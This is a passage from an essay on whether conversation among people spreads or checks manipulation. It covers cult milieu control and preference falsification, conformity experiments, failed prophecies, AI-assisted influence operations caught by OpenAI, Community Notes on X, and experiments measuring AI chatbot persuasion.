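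Out of a thousand workshop guests, then, about 40 were members two years later, 60 had joined and left, and 900 had never joined. Former members outnumbered current ones, and because they knew the life from the inside and had given it up, a leader has good reason to keep them away from those who remain.

### Plenty of talk, but not about doubts

In 1998, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki quoted his colleague Stephen Kent, who thought brainwashing was useful for keeping members rather than recruiting them. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had described what this might involve in 1961, after interviewing 40 people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China. He called its foundation "milieu control", which means control over what people can hear and say to others, and eventually what they dare to say to themselves.

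A group can exercise milieu control while letting people talk. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter observed a two-day Unification Church workshop filled with conversation. Organisers discouraged talk that strayed from the set themes and put enough members into each small discussion group to keep control of it. A guest with doubts therefore heard mostly from people who expressed none. Such talk can also make committed members' opinions more extreme, as discussion among like-minded people did in Colorado.

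Leaders have more power over people who live in a closed community. In 1977 the preacher Jim Jones moved most of his Peoples Temple from California to Jonestown, a jungle settlement in Guyana that grew to about a thousand people. His staff censored letters. Members criticised one another at public meetings and reported each other's complaints, which could lead to a beating or hard labour. Keeping outsiders away served the same purpose as the fake policeman's endless video call, but Jones also had to stop his followers from learning of each other's doubts.

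He didn't need many informers for that. If one member in ten reports what she hears, a doubter who confides in one person chosen at random runs a 10 percent risk of being reported. If the doubter sounds out ten people to learn whether his doubts are common, the chance that at least one of them informs on him is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. He argued that the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part, because people who opposed the regimes had hidden their opposition from each other too.

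Suppose that in a house of ten people, everyone except the leader has privately stopped believing. The boldest will admit it after hearing one other person do so, the next boldest after hearing two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs to hear nine. Nobody starts, so all nine keep chanting, and each has reason to think the others believe.

Then a former member visits and says what she thinks. The boldest member agrees with her, the next person speaks up after hearing two people, and by evening all nine have spoken. But if the leader expelled the second-boldest member last month, only the boldest speaks, because the next in line needs to hear three people and has heard only two. A leader can therefore prevent a revolt by punishing the first few people who complain, without changing anybody's mind.

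People who hide their doubts may help punish other doubters. In a 2009 study by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, participants in a wine tasting faced pressure to agree with a group's mistaken verdict. Those who gave in then publicly criticised the one person who hadn't. Criticising a dissenter is a way to look sincere, and it makes the next doubter think the group is full of believers.

Nobody knows how many cult members are only pretending to believe. Those who are pretending have no reason to tell a researcher, and former members may remember having doubts earlier than they did. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left such groups voluntarily, and many had slipped away without telling anyone, which is consistent with their having hidden their doubts. He also found that people often left after the group's insulation from the outside world broke down, or after they formed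 a close relationship that the group didn't supervise. Two people in such a relationship can discuss their doubts privately.

### One person who says it aloud

In Asch's line experiments, people often agreed with a plainly wrong majority, but a single ally could make a big difference. Participants also went along much less often when they could write their answers privately instead of saying them aloud, so many of the wrong answers did not reflect what people believed.

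Asch then varied what one other person in the room did. Stanley Milgram later made similar changes to his obedience experiments, in which a researcher told participants to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the results for each version.

| What the others did | How often participants went along |
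|---|---|
| **Asch** (share of answers) | |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 37% |
| One gave the right answer | 5–10% |
| One gave the right answer, then joined the majority | 28% after he switched |
| One gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's | 9% |
| **Milgram** (share of participants) | |
| Nobody else was giving shocks | 25 of 40 |
| Two fellow participants refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
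| Two fellow participants urged him to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Another participant pressed the switch for him | 37 of 40 |

In Asch's conformity experiments, an ally who gave an even worse answer than the majority still freed most participants to say what they saw, presumably because he showed that disagreement was possible. When the ally later switched to the majority's side, participants conformed almost as often as if they had never had an ally. When he instead left the room, saying that he had an appointment, some of his influence lasted. If that carries over to cults, a leader does better to make a doubter recant in public than to expel her.

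In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210. The experimenter told the real participant to go on without them, and 36 of 40 eventually refused. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of the experiment and found eight factors that reliably changed how many people continued to the highest shock. Peer pressure to disobey was one of them, but peer pressure to obey was not. The experimenter was already pushing people to obey, so peers who joined him added little.

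The participants were strangers who met for about an hour. One who rebelled risked an awkward conversation with the experimenter, while a cult member who rebels may lose her home, her marriage and every friend she has, including some she may have recruited herself. Asch's ally went unpunished, but if cult members see a dissenter beaten or thrown out, they learn both that someone shares their doubts and that they could be punished for voicing them. Archival researchers have also found discrepancies between how Milgram described his experiments and how he ran them. The results are good evidence that open dissent can free people who are only going along. They are much weaker evidence about people who sincerely believe, or about how many members of a cult fall into each group.

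### What happened when the flood didn't come

A famous study claimed that talk among believers can sustain a belief after events have refuted it. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined her group, posing as believers.

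No saucer came. Before dawn, Martin announced a new message that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the psychologists' account in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), followers who had waited together accepted this and eagerly told the newspapers, though they had avoided publicity before. Followers who faced the failure alone tended to give up their belief. Festinger and his colleagues argued that contradictory beliefs cause discomfort, which they called cognitive dissonance, and that a believer can reduce it by winning converts. They listed five conditions for this reaction, including support from other people.

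Even on this telling, the comparison between people who waited together and people who were alone was weak, because the most devoted followers were the most likely to be in Martin's house that night. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's newly opened papers and old UFO magazines to argue that much of the story was also false. The group had looked for converts for months before the date, published the prophecy and planned a book. The observers' own notes describe two followers working hard to win over visiting teenagers. The group dissolved soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. She went on to teach new followers for decades, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that they later compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

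The observers also took an active part in the group. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he played along. One observer invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two main followers, went after him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead answered that he himself had given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

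The observers affected Martin's group much as fake peers would, although they weren't working for her. At times they made up almost a third of the group. So the study can't show what a group of believers would have done by itself. It may be better evidence of how much a few planted members can influence a group, but it is only one case, and Riecken had much higher standing than an ordinary recruit.

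Kelly grants that belief in the new message lasted for up to several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFO beliefs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies in his paper that they had believed in aliens before they met Martin, and that the original study was about her prophecy. Both points can be true, because her followers could give up the prophecy and still believe in aliens.

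The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the wider theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a sceptical article in the New Yorker. They point to thousands of later experiments and note that the theory never predicted that believers would always react this way or that the effect would be permanent. In one of the experiments, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed in his divinity more strongly. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about individual minds, but it doesn't show that mutual support kept Martin's group going.

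Other failed prophecies offer a fairer test. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members came out with their faith intact, saying that God had tested them, but made no great effort to win converts. Hardyck and Braden suggested that the members may not have needed converts because they supported each other so strongly. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins studied a Baha'i sect whose leader had predicted nuclear war for 29 April 1980. By Kelly's summary, that sect lost members, conviction and enthusiasm.

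Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023) that counting the groups that survive a failed prophecy is misleading, because sociologists rarely study groups that break up within a week. He also rechecked five groups that an influential review had cited as survivors. He reports that two had fallen apart at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify what had happened to a fourth. Mutual support may well help a group through the first days after a failure, but the evidence that it does so for years comes mostly from groups that happened to last.

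### When former members get through

In 1977 a California magazine published accounts of beatings and fraud from people who had left the Peoples Temple. Former members and relatives of people in Jonestown then formed the Concerned Relatives, which pressed Congress to act. In November 1978 some of them flew to Guyana with Congressman Leo Ryan. On the first evening, a resident named Vernon Gosney slipped a visiting reporter a note asking for help getting out, and a child who saw it called out to the others. By the next afternoon, more than a dozen people had asked to leave with Ryan.

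That looks like the house of ten, with outsiders speaking first. But Ryan also brought aeroplanes and some hope of protection, so the residents who came forward may have needed a way out more than they needed to hear someone else's doubts. The protection failed, and Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip. More than 900 people died in Jonestown that day, most of them from poison. Some scholars think that pressure from the Concerned Relatives fed Jones's sense of siege. If so, the campaign that helped some people leave also made Jonestown more dangerous for those who stayed.

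NXIVM, an American company that sold self-improvement courses, is a clearer case of members sharing what they knew. It contained a secret society of women, who handed over nude photographs or damaging confessions as a guarantee of silence. Recruiters told them that women ran the society and hid that the company's founder, Keith Raniere, controlled it. Some members let themselves be branded with a symbol without knowing that it contained his initials. In 2017 several senior members left and told others what they had learned. That October, The New York Times reported that scores of people were leaving as word of the branding spread within the company.

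They passed on a fact that most members didn't have, like the text on the cyclist's phone, and people started to leave before the newspaper published anything. This makes it more likely that the talk mattered. But those who left also had reason to fear scandal and the police, and nobody counted how many would have left anyway. Prosecutors charged Raniere in 2018, and the company suspended its courses soon afterwards, so its later collapse is weak evidence about the effect of talk.

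The internet let former members reach people they had never met. From 1991, critics and former members of the Church of Scientology, which rejects the label "cult", traded stories and internal documents in an online newsgroup. The American Religious Identification Survey later estimated that the number of adult Scientologists in the United States fell from 55,000 in 2001 to 25,000 in 2008. That drop could easily be due to chance, because the survey interviewed only about 50,000 people each time, and the estimates correspond to roughly thirteen Scientologists in the first survey and six in the second. The same series of surveys showed a rise between 1990 and 2001, when the newsgroup was most active.

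Asking people why they left doesn't settle the matter either. Milgram reported that three quarters of the participants who defied him after seeing two others refuse said they would have stopped anyway. But only 15 of 40 stopped when they had no such example. Former members could also underestimate how much other people influenced their decision to leave, or overestimate it if a forum has since become their circle of friends.

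Findings also depend on which former members a researcher can find. In a survey of 426 former members by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, 70 percent had been through deprogramming, compared with 13 percent in Michael Langone's survey of 301. Researchers often find former members through organisations that help people leave, and those who left on their own and never spoke of it again are hard to reach.

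## Do disinformation campaigns weaken or grow as people pass them on?

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. Researchers use the term "influence operation" for a campaign that a government or hired firm secretly runs to sway public opinion. Unlike a cult leader, a government that plants a false story abroad can't expel people for talking to the wrong people. It usually wants its targets to talk, because it can't reach everyone itself.

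### How far did the story get?

Outsiders can rarely tell how many people's minds an influence operation changed, and the people running it often can't either. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo proposed rating operations by how far their material spreads, which anyone can check. The examples below are invented and follow a false story that a town's tap water is poisoned.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example |
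|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Members of a Facebook group against fluoride share it |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The same people share it on Telegram too |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Parents' groups on both platforms pick it up |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media | The local newspaper runs it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | A candidate for mayor repeats it |
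| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The council shuts off the water |

To rank higher on this scale, an operation needs other people to pass its material on, usually without knowing where it came from. But a story can spread widely without convincing many people. Brookings, the think tank that published the scale, presents it as a way to judge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for others. For example, a forged letter may fool a minister without ever spreading beyond her office.

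### What OpenAI has caught

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans accounts that use its models for influence operations and rates many of the operations on the scale Nimmo created before joining the company. Its first report, in May 2024, covered five operations. They mainly used AI to write posts and comments, and none rated higher than 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Later ratings ranged more widely.

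| Published | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 at most |
| June 2026 | Chinese comments and cartoons about US tariffs | 1 |
| August 2026 | Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank | Lower end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian comments on social media | 2 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under false names | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian operation in Latin America | 5 |

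One of the Chinese operators called his accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI reported in *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) that most of their posts got little or no response. The Russian accounts in the August report were part of a more elaborate effort, promoting an institute whose website listed Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled there, 34 were copies of other people's work. Typical posts still had few views, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

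The Iranian operators reported in October wrote batches of comments, which few people responded to. They also invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that small and medium outlets published almost 100 of these articles. One invented journalist posted on Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can write in the community section, but editors accepted articles from others.

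The Russian operation got its rating because of a single email. Its operators said they sent it to schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority, and told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), this public response made the operation the widest-reaching one OpenAI had found.

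The story spread far for an email, partly because of long-standing Polish anger about Bandera. We don't know whether it changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine. The operators' reports are poor evidence because they sometimes claimed credit for things others had done. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write those reports, so AI contributed little to the spread of the highest-rated operation.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and says that those that got their material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Part of this pattern comes from how reach is rated, since mainstream coverage puts an operation in Category Four by definition. The pattern still makes sense, because a fake account poses as a peer but has no friends, whether a person or an AI system writes its posts, while a newspaper already has readers who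 trust it.

### Unseen, or seen and rejected?

The low ratings could mean that people talked these stories over and saw through them, or that the stories never reached anyone.

Suppose one reader in a thousand normally shares posts of a certain kind, and a fake account's post of that kind gets 40 views and no shares. Even if readers like it as much as any other post, the chance that none of them shares it is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96 percent, so the lack of shares is almost no evidence of what they thought. If the post had 40,000 views, readers would normally have shared it about 40 times, and no shares would be strong evidence that they disliked it.

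Most of the failures OpenAI describes look more like the first case. Follower counts can make a post's audience seem larger than it is. In one operation, the only account with a substantial following was Focus Lens News, which had 17,000 followers. It had been inactive for years under another name, and OpenAI thought the operators might have taken it over from someone else. Many of those followers may have forgotten the account or stopped using the platform.

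Even when thousands of people saw a post and ignored it, each may have scrolled past without discussing it with anyone. To show that discussion made a campaign fail, a researcher would have to compare people who saw the material and could discuss it with similar people who saw it and couldn't. OpenAI's ratings involve no such comparison, so the failed operations are not evidence that people protect one another by talking.

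### Russian posts in American feeds

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during that year's presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds, which showed who could have seen the agency's posts.

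One percent of these people, or about 15, accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the Russian posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, the top 1 percent each had about 280 Russian posts a day in their feeds, while the bottom 90 percent averaged one every eleven days.

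Most people who saw the Russian accounts' posts saw them because someone they followed had retweeted them. By election day, retweets accounted for 75 to 80 percent of exposure, so ordinary users did most of the distribution, unpaid. But the posts mainly reached people who needed no persuading. Those who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents were.

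Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. Exposure was associated with a predicted fall of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Because nobody assigned the posts at random, this estimate doesn't show a causal effect. It also depends heavily on a few very exposed people, and people may not have read every post in their feeds. The study covers only Twitter and leaves out Russia's alleged hacking of political opponents.

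If the campaign failed to change votes, neither of the two explanations fits it well. The posts reached an estimated 32 million Americans' feeds at least once, so they weren't invisible, and there is no sign that the most exposed people, who already agreed with them, rejected them. In Colorado, discussion among like-minded citizens made them more extreme, but Eady and colleagues found no sign of the same shift in people exposed to Russian posts. Perhaps a few more posts added little to feeds already full of similar ones.

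### Strangers who correct a post together

On X (formerly Twitter), a reader who knows that a post is false can try to warn everyone else who sees it. Through Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers write short corrections, called notes, and rate how helpful other people's notes are. New volunteers must rate notes well before they can write their own. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

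The rule works roughly like this. A program looks at everyone's past ratings and fits the equation

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

It estimates the viewpoints from the ratings alone. If people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the last term accounts for the difference, and the note gets little credit for it. Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing volunteers rate two notes. The first pleases 90 percent of the left and 10 percent of the right, or 74 people. The second pleases 65 percent of each side, or 65 people. The first would win a simple vote, but the second is more likely to appear.

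This is an organised way of comparing notes within a group that is guaranteed to be mixed. But the volunteers don't have to discuss anything, so it is more like a vote than the conversations in which Klein and Epley's groups caught liars.

In an early test by X, people who saw notes on misleading posts were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost them than a control group. This shows that notes cause individuals to share less, but the effect on a post's total spread could be larger. If each person in a chain of reposts is 30 percent less likely to pass a post on, the post is only about a third as likely (0.7³) to get through three steps.

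Two later studies measured that spread. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, compared posts with displayed notes to similar posts whose notes never appeared, and estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 62 percent. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each post with a weighted average of others with a similar history, and found a reduction of 46 percent. They studied only a few months of 2023, for which the first team's estimates were also lower. Both results support a causal effect, provided that the posts with notes would have spread like the comparison posts if no note had appeared. Checks with false dates or false treatment groups gave no reason to doubt this assumption.

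Over a post's whole life, however, Slaughter and colleagues found that a note reduced reposts by only 11.6 percent, because most of the reposts came before the note appeared. Without a note, a post would have had about 2,230 reposts on average. About 1,670 of these, or three quarters, came before the note, which then reduced the remaining 560 to about 300.

Community Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by about 25 percent, while those that took more than 47 hours made practically no difference. Posts with these late notes got more views and replies than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had forgotten. Chuai and colleagues found that notes appeared after a median delay of 18 hours, but posts that eventually got a note had received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. This delay may be why *Did the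 Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant fall in retweets or likes after X expanded the system.

Most notes never appear; Chuai and colleagues report that 10 percent did. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 88 percent of notes on health never got enough ratings for a decision. Agreement is also hardest to reach on the subjects that matter most to campaigns. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which accurate notes were less likely to pass when the topic was more polarising. In simulations it cites, even a small share of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. A sender with some fake peers among the raters might do the same on purpose.

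AI has made it easier to write Community Notes. X has let bots submit drafts since June 2025, and since February 2026 its own model has drafted notes that volunteers then improve, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. But people still have to rate the notes. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes rose by 59 percent while ratings per note fell by 35 percent, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3 percent (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

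Ordinary users dispute misleading posts faster than notes do. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99 percent of the misleading ones had replies disputing them within two hours, while notes took 24 hours on average. But readers have to open the replies to see the correction, and it may be buried among many others that support the author.

Notes also worked better on some readers than on others. They shortened the chains of people reposting from one another by more than the fall in total reposts would explain. Slaughter and colleagues think this may be because people close to the author share his views or feel loyal to him, while those further along the chain don't. Notes may not change the author's own posting much. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in later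 misleading posts by authors whose posts got a displayed note, compared with authors whose posts didn't.

It is also unclear how many readers who stop sharing a post have stopped believing it, since some may just not want to endorse it in public. These studies cover misleading posts of every kind, most of which probably come from people who believe them, so the results can't show how well notes work against an organised campaign.

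### Clubs, loudspeakers and roommates

Loyalty among people who know each other can greatly help propaganda. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth collected data on clubs in 229 German towns and cities between the wars, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' associations. People joined the Nazi party faster in places with more clubs per resident. An increase of one standard deviation in clubs per resident, roughly a typical difference between towns, was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry.

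A choir member who joined the party could bring it up after rehearsal with people who had known him for years, much as Mormons win converts among their friends. But sociable towns may have differed from others in ways that also favoured the Nazis. The researchers controlled for many such differences and also used the strength of clubs in the nineteenth century, before the Nazi party existed to influence them. These checks make it more plausible that clubs helped the party recruit, but they don't prove it. In German states with more stable governments, the density of clubs was not clearly linked to joining the party, so the same kinds of friendships could be harmless under different political conditions.

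Friends can spread a message by repeating it, but they can also strengthen it just by having heard it too. In a 2019 study in an indigenous community in Oaxaca, Mexico, Eric Arias tested the effects of a radio soap opera that condemned violence against women. Some residents got a recording to hear at home, while others heard it at a community meeting or over the village loudspeaker. Arias found no evidence that listening privately changed people's attitudes. People who heard it publicly rejected violence more strongly, but they also became more pessimistic about whether it would decline.

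The loudspeaker made a private message public. Like Paluck's listeners in Rwanda, people in the square knew that their neighbours had heard it too and might judge them by it. Arias assigned some of the listening at random, which supports a causal reading, but for the loudspeaker he also relied on hills that blocked the sound from part of the community. The study covers only one place and one programme. Its message was benign, but nothing in the mechanism requires that, and dictators have also used loudspeakers.

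Chen and Yang (2019) studied whether true information spreads in the same way. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half didn't use it at all, and hardly any of the others read foreign news. Some students also got temporary encouragement, including paid quizzes whose answers were in foreign newspapers. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. Their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially, and the changes lasted as long as the study followed them.

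Their roommates learned some of the news as well, but not much. Because chance decided who got access and encouragement, the effects on the students are causal, and the evidence on roommates is much stronger than a comparison of friends who chose each other. Chen and Yang calculated that, with so little demand for uncensored news and so little passing between friends, Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people got access. True news thus met the same obstacle as most of the operations OpenAI caught, which is that few people looked at it. (A student may also have had good reasons not to discuss forbidden news in a shared bedroom.)

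China's censors seem to worry less about what people think than about what they might do together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the government or its leaders were no more likely to be removed than others. Censors concentrated on posts about events that had drawn crowds or might, including posts that supported the government.

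Timur Kuran's argument implies that criticism alone should worry a regime, because people who hide their doubts can learn from it that others share them. The censors apparently tolerated that risk, perhaps because the government also learns from complaints which local officials are making people angry. The 2013 findings were observational. In an experiment the next year, the same researchers wrote posts, submitted them at random to Chinese sites and saw the same pattern, so the content of a post does affect whether censors remove it. Neither study measured how many protests the censors prevented.

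One of the topics they removed was table salt. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation, and crowds rushed to buy it. The rumour was false and had nothing to do with the government, but it got many people to do the same thing on the same day.

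## What do AI persuasion tests on separate individuals show?

Nobody knows how many people in Zhejiang heard the salt rumour, who told them, or how many would have bought salt that week anyway. Researchers who test AI persuasion know such things about their participants because they choose at random who hears the persuader. To keep this control, they have each participant meet the persuader alone.

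### One person and one chatbot

In the standard test, a participant first rates from 0 to 100 how much she agrees with a statement, such as that her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. A computer then randomly assigns her to one of two groups. In the first, she chats by text with an AI model instructed to persuade her to agree. In the control group, she chats about something unrelated or doesn't chat at all. She then rates the statement again. If the first group's final ratings average 58 and the control group's average 46, the effect is 12 points.

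*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is probably the largest public study of AI persuasion on separate individuals. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people in the UK talked with 19 models about politics, and that their views moved by about 10 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 41 percent more than a single written message from the same model.

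*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI models persuade others. The researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the first three of four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes.

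| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research, and their choice of issues | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
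| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had lied.

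Participants judged those claims alone, within minutes. In ordinary life, people who remember uncovering a lie mostly did so through physical evidence or somebody who knew better, and a participant in the test has little chance of finding either. So the test may overstate how convincing a chatbot's false claims would remain after a week among friends.

A large number of claims may also be hard to pass on. A participant who has read 37 claims in 14 minutes won't repeat them all to her husband, and he may hear only that a charge on drivers "makes sense when you look into it". But two friends who talked to the same chatbot might remember different claims. Each would then seem to give the other new, independent reasons, although they all came from the same chatbot. Tests on separate individuals can't measure either effect.

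### From opinions to actions

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants had first talked to an AI model, and others to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked to the model gave about 21 pence more.

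The sum was small, and participants made the choice right after the conversation. But the money was real, so the result is harder to dismiss as polite answers on a questionnaire.

Changing opinions and changing behaviour may also take different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as also finding that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act politically. Telling a friend is also a behaviour, so opinion ratings may be a poor guide to whether people do it.

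### What was left when participants went home?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 responded, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the effect of talking to an AI model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be due to chance. In a separate follow-up on donations after about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured persistence over a shorter period and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

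Participants had months to discuss the subject with friends and family, and those conversations may explain some of the decline. But people also forget arguments, see the news and drift back to what they thought before. The researchers didn't vary whether participants talked to anyone, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from conversation.

The friends were also the wrong friends for this purpose. If Hackenburg's participants had been a random sample of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, and each had ten friends, the chance that a given participant had a fellow participant among those friends would be about one in 800. For the mayoral candidate who texts every fifth voter in a small town, the equivalent figure is 89 percent. (Some people do recruit their friends to survey sites, so one in 800 is probably too low, but not by enough to matter.)

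A follow-up survey therefore measures how a participant's opinion holds up when most of the people around them never heard from the persuader. It can't show what happens when half of someone's friends have heard from the same sender. It also doesn't count spillover to friends, because nobody surveys them. A participant who persuaded her brother the next day but later forgot the whole conversation would count as a failure.

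### Eight weeks with a chatbot that has an agenda

People in these tests have agreed to a conversation in which someone argues with them. Most people use chatbots for other purposes, and a sender who controls one might slip in an argument when the subject comes up. Kalla (2026) tested this approach on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

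Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open attempt at persuasion in conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

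That conclusion is sound for this kind of sender, but the small average could have arisen in two ways. The policy may have come up for only one user in ten, with the chatbot moving those users by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. The average over all users would then be 0.034, matching the real result, even though the hidden argument worked nearly as well as the open one. Or the policy may have come up for everybody and hardly anyone changed their view. The first case would be more promising for a campaign's texting bot, which can raise the subject itself. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

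The stealth chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so two friends who disagreed about the policy would have heard it take opposite sides, much as the shopkeeper and the cyclist heard opposite promises from the candidate. If the friends had compared their chats, they would have had good reason to stop trusting it. A company that did this to millions of customers would run that risk every day. The risk is very small in an experiment with a few thousand participants who mostly don't know one another.

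### What does it cost to get a listener?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Most tests measure only whether the voter accepts the message.

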